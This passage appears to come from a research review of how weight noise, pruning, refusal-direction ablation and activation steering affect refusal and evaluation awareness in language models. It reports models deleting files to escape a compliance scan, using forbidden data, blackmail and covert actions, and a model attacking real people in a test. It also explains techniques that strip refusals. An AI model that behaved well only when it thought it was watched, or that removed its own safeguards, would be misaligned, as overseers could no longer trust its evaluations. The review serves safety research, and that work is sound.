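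These rates count a prompt as a success if noise in at least one layer produced a harmful reply. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each prompt had 32 chances. If each chance succeeded independently 10% of the time, the overall rate would be 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. Judging errors could also raise the rate, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, again independently, would produce an overall rate of 81% for a model that never complied.

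The success rate at the single most vulnerable layer, 41% for Llama and 45% for Qwen, is more informative. Choosing that layer after seeing the results still exaggerates the effect somewhat. But repeated tests of Llama with three different draws of noise gave 42%, 56% and 65%, so the effect is real, though it varies a good deal with the draw.

The noise was also very strong. Gu and colleagues gave it the same spread as the activations, whereas Liu and colleagues never went above 12%. Qwen's text got noticeably worse, with perplexity rising from 4.0 to 7.8. The experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that heavy noise in a sensitive layer can break refusals without turning every reply into gibberish. But because they did not measure the models' abilities under noise, it can't show that refusals break before abilities do.

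### Why a small change survives large noise

Safety training changes the weights so little that it is surprising it survives random noise at all. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B as about 26, using the same measure of length as above. Noise at the edge of the chat model's basin has a length of about 251. Post-training typically changed each weight by 0.0003, and the noise is ten times that size.

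Part of the explanation is that training changes many weights in a coordinated way, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In a row of 4,096 weights that each multiply an input of 1, training that raises every weight by 0.0003 raises the output by about 1.2. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, ten times as large, typically changes the output by only √4,096 × 0.003, or about 0.19. Real training is never this coordinated, but small changes from training can still outweigh much larger random ones for the same reason.

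The geometry also shows that random noise almost never undoes post-training, so post-training is not like a cover that noise can strip away. To turn the chat model back into the base model, noise would have to move the weights 26 units in one exact direction. Noise of 0.003 per weight typically moves them only 0.003 along any direction chosen in advance, which is nearly 9,000 times too short. It also disturbs everything the model computes, including what the base model could already do.

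A chosen direction can be far more destructive than random noise. Chen and colleagues searched for the direction that did the most damage, and the smallest shift they tried along it destroyed every ability they measured. By contrast, ten steps of training on harmful examples removed Qwen's refusals but left its knowledge, mathematics and coding intact. Gu and colleagues doubled their success rate at Llama's worst layer, from 41% to 82%, by replacing random noise with a push calculated to make a harmful reply more likely. Refusals can evidently be removed without destroying abilities, but random damage is a poor way to do it.

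Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who propose a safer way to fine-tune models, describe the safety basin as narrow. They define an alignment direction as the difference in weights between a safe model and an unaligned one. They report that changing the weights along this direction largely preserves safety, while changes at right angles to it quickly destroy safety. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, including those that Peng and colleagues tried. The angle alone therefore can't explain why Peng and colleagues found a fairly robust basin while Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a narrow one. The size of the steps or the particular directions chosen must account for some of the difference.

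Model size also matters. Chen and colleagues found no real basin in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, while the basin in the 32-billion version was nearly twice as wide as in the 7-billion version. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in Llama 2 13B than in the 7B model. But Llama 2 13B was the most resistant of the eight models that Gu and colleagues compared, which included one with 70 billion weights.

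### Training a model to withstand noise

If noise breaks refusals because a suppressed disposition works against them, more safety training might restrain that disposition only a little, and training with noise might not help at all. If noise breaks refusals because the model was never trained to refuse under noise, a small amount of that training should help.

Gu and colleagues tried this by training models for 20 steps with noise in their vulnerable layers, then averaging the new weights with the old. On held-out attacks, the success rate at the worst layer fell from 36% to 13% in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35% to 30% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on school mathematics problems fell by four points for Qwen and three for Llama.

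Liu and colleagues report that 100 more steps of ordinary safety training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful answers from 10.7% to 6.7% without noise, and from 25.7% to 21.1% with 10% activation noise. Noise added about 15 points before the extra training and 14 points after it. The training made the model safer at every noise level but hardly less sensitive to noise. This fits the report that deeper safety training gives no extra protection. Ten more steps of a method that tests the model at slightly perturbed weights reduced noise's effect to about 13 points.

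Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch with noise in its weights. Without noise, its prediction error was slightly higher than that of a normally trained model (3.11 against 3.05). Under the heaviest noise, its error was 3.52, while the normally trained model's was 7.41. Neither model had safety training, yet the normally trained one was similarly fragile, and training with noise similarly reduced the fragility. Sensitivity to noise is therefore weak evidence that a model has concealed dispositions.

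A model's resistance to noise is weak evidence that it isn't hiding an aim. If developers trained the model with noise while it was hiding one, the training could make the hiding more robust, along with the rest of its behavior.

### What noise without content can show

Noise can also make a model refuse more. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals. Four of their six prompts for Llama 2 7B worked on the intact model, but fewer worked on some slightly noised copies. Six prompts is a very small sample, though Vicuna 7B showed the same sensitivity to noise. When Vicuna ran without its system prompt, some slightly noised copies also refused ordinary harmful requests more often than the original did. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) use this effect as a defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. Their method adds random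 noise to the numbers that represent the words of a prompt and combines the results as the model writes each token.

These results are easier to explain if noise disrupts whichever process is more fragile than if it always releases an underlying willingness to do harm. Attackers often tune a jailbreak to one exact set of weights, so a small change to those weights can make the jailbreak fail while the model's refusal still works.

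Random noise contains no instructions, so if a model writes coherent ones after noise is added, that is good evidence that it could already write them. It is much weaker evidence that the model prefers to write them, because the same noise also causes arithmetic errors, which nobody would call preferences. Even a tendency that persists across many samples of noise may only mean that the model is likely to start its reply with certain phrases, such as "Here are", when it fails to refuse.

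As in the quantization tests, the user supplied the harmful purpose, so even the clearest rise in compliance shows at most that the model lost a restraint. Tests that use noise to detect sandbagging or extract secrets can show more, because the prompt does not already contain the hidden ability or information.

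## What do pruning and ablation show about how refusal is built?

Random noise disturbs a whole model at once, so it can't show which part produces a refusal. Researchers can test a single component by removing only that component, much as neurologists learned what different regions of the brain do partly by studying patients with damage in one place. If refusals disappear and nothing else changes, the model needed that component for refusing and for little else.

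### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations that harmful and harmless instructions produced in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged the activations for each kind of instruction and subtracted one average from the other:

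*d* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging cancels much of what varies between individual instructions, such as their length, so *d* mostly reflects what sets harmful instructions apart as a group. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 4, gives the refusal direction, the unit vector *r* = (1, 0).

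Directional ablation removes the part of an activation *x* that lies along *r*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

The product *x* · *r* measures how far *x* extends in the direction *r*. For *x* = (3, 4) and *r* = (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so *x*′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Ablation sets the number that separated harmful from harmless instructions to zero and leaves the other number unchanged, whereas random noise would have changed both.

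This ablation stopped most of the models' refusals on a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction *d* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one version of Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing the refusal direction barely changed the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. The one consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama 3 70B fell from 61.8% to 59.5% on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes topics close to those that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories. By contrast, the activation noise that raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful answers by 15 points also lowered its ability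 by 11 points.

The same refusal mechanism can fail in an intact model. When the researchers added a specially chosen string to harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. This suggests that some prompt attacks temporarily suppress the direction that ablation permanently removes, though the researchers tested only one such string on one model.

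### More than one direction

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, but Arditi and colleagues say it might represent something like harm or danger. Their results also show that it doesn't account for every refusal. Without a system prompt, the ablated Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of requests. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it did so for only 23%, so it evidently had some other way to avoid giving them. Qwen 7B showed no such drop, giving harmful answers to 75% of requests without a system prompt and 79% with one.

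*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a common core shared by all the refusals, with additional features that affect their style. Removing a direction left other refusal components in place.

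### Pruning can weaken refusal or strengthen it

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. These made up about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell only slightly. Removing about 2.5% of the models' ranks, which are patterns that each span a whole matrix of weights, had a similar effect.

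Three per cent of seven billion weights is still 210 million. The method also excluded any weight that mattered for both safety and ordinary use, so it was bound to find weights that the model could do without and still keep most of its general ability. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and the method would have excluded the weights for understanding. The experiment therefore shows only that part of the refusal process is separate from general ability.

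Wei and colleagues froze those weights and retrained the rest of the model on an attacker's examples, but freezing preserved refusals only when the changes to the model were minor. They suggest that the retraining created new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) removed the weights that seemed to matter least. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the signal it receives. A weight of 0.07 on a signal of strength 10 scores 0.7, so it outranks a weight of 0.31 on a signal of strength 1. They pruned only the attention parts of each layer, which move information between tokens. They tested three models with seven billion weights each on 225 harmful tasks, placing each task inside ten jailbreak prompts.

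Removing 10% to 20% of these weights made Llama 2 refuse more often, by 8.5% on average across five categories of harm. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral did not. At 30%, Llama 2 became less safe than before pruning. Garbled answers can't explain the improvement, because the evaluator counted irrelevant or incompetent attempts as successful attacks. Llama 2 also lost little ability at 20%, where its general knowledge score fell from 48.3% to 47.5%.

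Pruning may have weakened the jailbreaks more than it strengthened refusal. Hasan and colleagues found that the story around each harmful task drew less of the pruned models' attention away from the task. On a separate set of 5,720 harmful prompts, the intact Llama 2 refused 5,699 and the version pruned by 20% refused 5,706, but the intact model's score left almost no room to improve.

The two pruning studies used the same version of Llama 2 and got opposite results because they removed different weights. In one of them, removing a fifth of the attention weights made refusal stronger, which should not have happened if refusal were simply a weak layer over a strong harmful tendency.

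### Neurons and layers

Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and contains units called neurons. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons that make a reply open with a word such as "Sorry" rather than "Sure". They identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B. Switching these off shrank the gap between the model's scores for the two kinds of opening by 57% on 200 new harmful prompts. Switching off 50 random neurons changed the gap by 0.2%.

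Of the model's replies to 520 harmful requests, 80% changed in form, but only three complied, all with disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. These neurons seem to control how the model refuses more than whether it does. A phrase list could easily count such warnings as compliance. Wei and colleagues used one, which is a reason to be cautious about the 90% they report.

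Liu, Li and Wu also report a smaller test in which switching off the same 50 neurons "flipped" 12 of 14 refusals to compliance. They checked only the first 60 tokens of each reply and may have counted warnings as compliance, so the larger test is more reliable. They attribute the warnings to pretraining, although Qwen could also have learned to give them in post-training.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) also shows that refusals can fall sharply while replies become only somewhat more harmful. Silencing 0.1% of feed-forward activations cut refusal rates by 32 to 85 percentage points in eight chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and the replies stayed coherent. But a judge model's harmfulness scores for the replies rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models.

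Removing a component shows whether a model needs it to refuse, but testing whether the component is enough to produce refusal requires adding it to a model that lacks it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. For one pair, they used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights made the second model refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse eight.

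They then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added the most useful block at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across two pairs of models, but on the 100 prompts this block alone produced only 13 refusals. Six of the seven blocks together produced 64, and adding the last one lowered the total to 61, so the blocks' effects are not additive. The copied feed-forward weights also restored 33 of 100 refusals that the safety-trained model had wrongly given to harmless prompts.

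These studies don't agree on where refusal is located. The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B were in the last fifth of its layers, well after the block that Zong and colleagues found. Switching off the neurons that the same method picked out in Gemma 2 9B had no effect. When Liu, Li and Wu compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the largest weight changes were all in the attention components, and the neurons they had identified had hardly changed. They suggest that the model learned during post-training to send signals through existing neurons. A component can therefore be necessary for refusal even if safety training barely changed it.

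### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that stops refusing might no longer recognise that a request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and fail to act on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second explanation. They examined a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests resembled each other whether or not the model went on to refuse, but by the end of the prompt, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were more like those for other accepted requests.

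Researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along a harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests left its internal signal of harm largely unchanged.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the question test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it seemed to reverse 23%, but none when the strength of the push was controlled.

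The same study used checkpoints from throughout OLMo-3 7B's training to trace when each ability developed. By the end of pretraining, the model's representation of moral content was almost fixed, and post-training rotated it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine similarity to the nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, although unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.07. *SafeEvo* reported a much stronger precursor in the base version of Llama-3-8B, but it studied a different model and compared circuits rather than directions. Both results suggest that post-training builds on at least a trace of refusal already in the base model.

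Ablating OLMo-3's refusal direction reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly affected its accuracy on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of ablation lowered that accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. So refusal is easier to separate from moral judgement in some models than in others.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie inside 14 models, in standard deviations. An altered version of Gemma 2 9B complied with all 20 harmful requests it was given, yet its separation was 4.5, close to the original's 4.7. A retrained Llama 3.1 8B complied 97% of the time and had a separation of 5.5, against 5.7 for the original. These estimates are imprecise, and the altered Gemma's true separation could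 plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.6. Two base models had separations below 1, which seems to conflict with the OLMo-3 results. But Messenger measured only the final token of each prompt, and a base model may represent harm elsewhere.

Some attacks also impair the model's recognition of harm. According to *HARC* (2026), an attack that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both the harmfulness and refusal signals in the prompt, whereas a well-known role-play attack suppressed only the refusal signal.

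A model that represents a request as harmful and complies anyway resembles the drinkers in the weapon task, who often knew they had pressed the wrong key. But an internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones doesn't show that the model disapproves of the harmful ones, any more than a signal that separates French from English shows that it prefers French.

### Safety built in during pretraining

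If refusal is easy to remove because developers add it last, models that learn about safety from the start should keep more of it. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues tested this in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) by applying the same kind of directional ablation to ten models. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for ablating refusal.) Six were versions of SmolLM2, at 1.7 billion weights, that differed in how developers had treated unsafe material in the pretraining text. The other four (the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B) had gone through ordinary safety training after pretraining. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the ablation.

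Of the six versions, the one that lost the fewest refusals had received the most safety measures. Its developers had filtered out unsafe text, rewritten some of it as educational material, added examples of refusing, and labeled harmful content. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused more harmful requests than any other before the ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The standard SmolLM2 also lost many.

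The results for the larger models don't follow the same pattern. Llama 3.3 lost more refusals than GLM-4, but Qwen3 lost none, even though it had no comparable safety pretraining. So safety pretraining is apparently not the only thing that can preserve refusals under this ablation.

It is also unclear whether the ablation removed the right direction. Agnihotri and colleagues say they subtracted each group's own average before looking for the main direction of variation. That would discard the difference between the averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to define the refusal direction. If a model kept refusing, its safety training might be robust, or the ablation might have missed its refusal direction.

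The comparison among the SmolLM2 versions is still useful because they are the same size and went through the same procedure. It suggests that training can spread safety behaviour more widely through a model, so whether safety is a cover or part of the model may depend on how developers trained it. But the study has no error bars, and 50 prompts can't reliably detect small differences. It also concludes that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but it didn't test a version pretrained with refusal examples as the only safety measure. The version that combined refusal examples with filtered and rewritten text held up better than the version without refusal examples.

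### Removing refusal does not reveal a motive

In one example from Arditi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a president after its refusal direction was removed. The prompt had asked for the article, so the loss of refusal is enough to explain why the model wrote it.

If the refusal direction had been suppressing a hidden aim, removing it should also have changed the model's behaviour in conversations without harmful requests. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues found no apparent change in the model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. This is some evidence against such an aim, though they were not testing for one.

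The paper's yoga example is another reason for caution. Adding the refusal direction made Gemma write a fluent argument that yoga is unsafe, but nobody would conclude that Gemma had secretly disapproved of yoga. It is no more reasonable to infer a secret wish to defame people from a fluent article written after the direction is removed. Adding a direction puts a signal into the model, while ablation only takes one out, but fluency isn't evidence of a preference in either case.

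Researchers could test for lost restraint more directly with matched pairs like those of Zong and colleagues, by comparing the ablated model's answers with those of a counterpart that never had safety training.

A hidden aim might also be unrelated to the refusal direction. The data-selling model that Clymer and colleagues trained behaved well when told it was closely monitored, and no user had asked it to do anything it would need to refuse. To expose that kind of concealment, researchers would have to find and remove whatever in the model represents the monitoring.

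## What happens when a model's awareness of being tested is suppressed?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may mention the test in its reply, or the recognition may show only in its internal activity. The data-selling model that Clymer and colleagues trained had a crude version of this ability. Testing such a model stops the behavior that the test is meant to detect.

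Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested comes closer to a test for concealment than damaging its ability to refuse does. Ablating the refusal direction removes the good behaviour itself, so the model's compliance afterwards tells us little about why it used to refuse. If researchers suppress only its recognition of a test, the model can still refuse, so if it misbehaves, that recognition was probably part of why it had behaved well.

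### Finding the signal and pushing against it

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025), the company's report on the tests it ran before releasing the model, describes the method in detail. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, called a feature, tends to be active on one kind of text, so researchers can label it by reading the passages that activate it most. They then compared feature activity in the finished model with activity in a snapshot from early in its post-training, using prompts that tempt a model to misbehave. On one set of these prompts, the feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" showed the largest increase in activity. Features for fiction and machine-generated text also became more active on some of the test sets.

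The researchers also exaggerated what training had changed. For each candidate next word, they took Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and added the amount by which it exceeded the score from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. For example, if "test" scored 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, its exaggerated score would be 3. The exaggerated version pointed out tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. The ordinary model therefore seems to contain some information about tests that it doesn't always state.

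Other directions came from pairs of sentences. Subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" leaves a direction for fiction. In all, the researchers tried 14 directions, ten of them features and four from sentence pairs. To suppress a direction *v*, they subtracted a fixed amount of it from the activation *x* at every token:

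*x*′ = *x* − λ*v*

This is called steering, and it differs from directional ablation, which removes only as much of a direction as is present. In the earlier example, ablation turned the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). Steering along the same direction with λ = 5 would turn it into (−2, 4), pushing the first coordinate past zero. Strong steering may therefore cause a model to miss the signs of a test, and could even make a contrived scenario register as more real than an ordinary conversation would.

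### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its test awareness suppressed

The main experiment used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a motive to do wrong and an apparent chance to get away with it. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasts testing with conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its original refusal had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

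Across the whole set, the unsteered model remarked on the test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these remarks less common. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1% and 5% for others, and reached 8–9% at most. When the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the test-related ones, remarks about tests fell by less and the model never misbehaved.

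If any strong perturbation could make the model misbehave, perturbing the random features should have done so too. The result is therefore evidence against the perturbation having created a new fault, and it gives some support to the view that the model was concealing an existing disposition. But ten features are a small sample. If one in five unrelated features could cause misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time.

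The control also doesn't cover the four sentence-pair directions, and the file deletion happened under one of them. Anthropic gave all the features the same length but scaled those four directions separately, so the random features were not matched to them. Anthropic also chose the strength of the push by trial and error, looking for large effects without garbled text, and a strength that suits test-related features may not be the one at which random features do the most damage.

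The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates how often the model would misbehave if it took the scenarios to be real. Anthropic points out that even this figure is no higher than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%, but on 100 prompts a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

The comparison is clearer on another test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in all 50 scenarios and never misbehaved. When its awareness was suppressed, it misbehaved in at most a few of the 50, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On a test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. So awareness of being tested can't explain all of its good behaviour, unless steering left much of that awareness intact.

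Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ordinary tests. Some of them give the model no context to distinguish them from real use, and its behaviour improved on those too. The early snapshot also supports this conclusion. It misbehaved slightly even without steering, and suppressing its awareness of being tested increased misbehaviour more than in the finished model, in some cases beyond Claude Sonnet 4's rate. Later training evidently added some restraint that did not depend on recognising a test.

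### The same experiment on Claude Opus 4.5

Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios much like the honeypots, and Anthropic suspected that these had made the model so alert to tests. Anthropic left such scenarios out when it trained Claude Opus 4.5, but the new model still remarked on tests about as often. Anthropic attributes this partly to training the model to think about the motives behind a user's prompt.

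The researchers repeated the steering with somewhat different directions and tests, applying each direction at a quarter of the activations' average length. Steering affected behaviour less than it had in Sonnet 4.5, and the comparison with random features was also less clear-cut. The table includes results from automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario, plays it out over several turns and flags misconduct.

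| Model and test | Suppressing test-related directions | Suppressing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | Misbehaviour rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Stayed at 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, audits | Misbehaviour rose under several directions | Changes well below the largest test-related ones |
| Opus 4.5, audits | Modest rise | Similar but smaller rise |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Slight rise under some directions | No rise |
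| Opus 4.5, deceiving users and flattery | Worse under several directions, better under some | Sometimes as large a change |

In the Opus 4.5 audits, suppressing test awareness increased misbehaviour, but steering the model with random features produced part of the same increase. Only the remainder can count as evidence of concealment, because the steering itself caused the rest. On deception and flattery, random features sometimes had as large an effect, so those results give almost no reason to think that test awareness had been improving the model's scores. The blackmail result is the best evidence of concealment in Opus 4.5, but the increase was slight, and steering changed nothing on the tests of research sabotage and of framing someone for a crime.

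### Later models: more awareness, fewer estimates of its effect

Awareness of being tested has become more common. Anthropic withheld full results for blackmail and similar scenarios from the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. A model that can make this distinction has the information it needs to behave differently outside tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

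Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an uncertain way to measure its awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic traced most of the increase to refusals, which were more frequent and worded differently. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in the model's internal activity and again studied the effects of suppressing it.

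Anthropic reported a different measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026 with the same weights as Claude Fable 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

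This figure does not measure the rate of hidden misconduct. The model might have chosen not to play along with an artificial story, and it might have made an equally good choice if it had believed the story. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were flawed attempts to estimate this effect.

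### Does steering also hide the wrongdoing?

A direction that represents fakery may also represent wrongdoing. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" makes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, and several honeypots involve falsified records or concealed payments. Suppressing this feature might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing in the scenario. The model would then delete evidence because it no longer recognised a cover-up, whether or not it thought it was being tested.

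Anthropic thought it unlikely that its directions mix test awareness with ethics, because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent ethics. This reasoning is convincing for the sentence pairs but less so for a feature that promotes the word "fraud". Training also strengthened recognition of tests and recognition of ethical issues together. On the honeypots, the feature that grew second most was for refusals and cautious language, and the fifth was for harmful requests for instructions.

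In two audits, though, the steered model plainly recognised the harm. In one, the model had to improve a content filter, and the available data included real users' data marked "DO NOT USE". The unsteered model excluded that data, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used it and wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy". In the other, the model was told to put responsible conduct first while managing a mine whose runoff was poisoning three villages. The steered model listed 47 patients with acute poisoning and called the effects on health "a manageable trade-off". Anthropic chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they can't show how often the model recognised harm and went ahead.

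Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card reports that, even without steering, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals while its internal activity indicates awareness that the actions are transgressive.

Steering might instead reduce how much the model deliberates. *Section 4b*, a summary of the alignment tests on Mythos Preview, describes experiments with directions for emotions, which are unrelated to tests. Steering the model towards calm or relaxation reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia did the opposite. Suppressing suspicion could have a similar effect to adding calm, and the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before misconduct in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode of taking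 every obvious action, or slightly impaired its reasoning.

A random feature is a poor control for this problem, because most features probably have little effect on deliberation. A better control would be a direction that shortens the model's deliberation as much as suppressing test awareness does, without changing whether the model recognises a test. If that direction caused as much misbehaviour, the case for concealment would largely disappear.

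Test awareness may also overlap with sycophancy, or flattering agreement. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20B with features for sycophancy raised its awareness of tests about as much as steering with features for scheming. A steering direction that works on one set of prompts can also have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on another, according to work by Tan and colleagues cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

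Editing a model's written reasoning avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't push the activations directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes deleting a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, after which the model took covert actions more often. Inserting such remarks from another transcript made covert actions less common. The effect was only partial, possibly because the edits left some unspoken awareness in place. But steering and editing are very different interventions, and it would be surprising for both to change behaviour in the same direction if steering merely damaged the model.

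### What kind of restraint is it?

Even if test awareness restrains a model, the model is not necessarily hiding an aim. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. If so, awareness works like the "AIDS KILLS" stamp on a drinker's hand, a cue that favours caution when other cues don't. The model would behave worse without the cue, so its good test results would still be misleading, even though it had not been trying to deceive anyone.

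The content of the misbehaviour mostly fits this account. In the audits, the steered Sonnet 4.5 went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed most during training, though it says its search could have missed them. By the earlier tests, this pattern looks more like lost restraint than a revealed aim. The honeypots are harder to classify, because nobody asked the model to delete the files. But the scenario supplied the motive, the opportunity and the delete command, so the deletion is weak evidence of an aim that the model would pursue elsewhere.

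Some evidence suggests that the same signal affects the intact model. Anthropic sampled 1,000 replies from the early snapshot, ten for each honeypot. The model hardly ever mentioned a test and misbehaved in the same reply. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activity of four test-related features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Lewis's account of dispositions requires this kind of evidence that the cause of the steered behaviour was already present and active before anyone steered the model. However, the prediction was weak, and most of the variation between replies had other causes.

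Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, described in *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still took covert actions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the incident in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

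Suppressing a model like this one's sense that the scenario was fake might improve its behaviour if that sense was driving the attacks, but might change nothing if it was only an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the scenario is a simulation. Newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. Steering with good controls could help settle that disagreement.

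### A model whose behaviour outside tests is known

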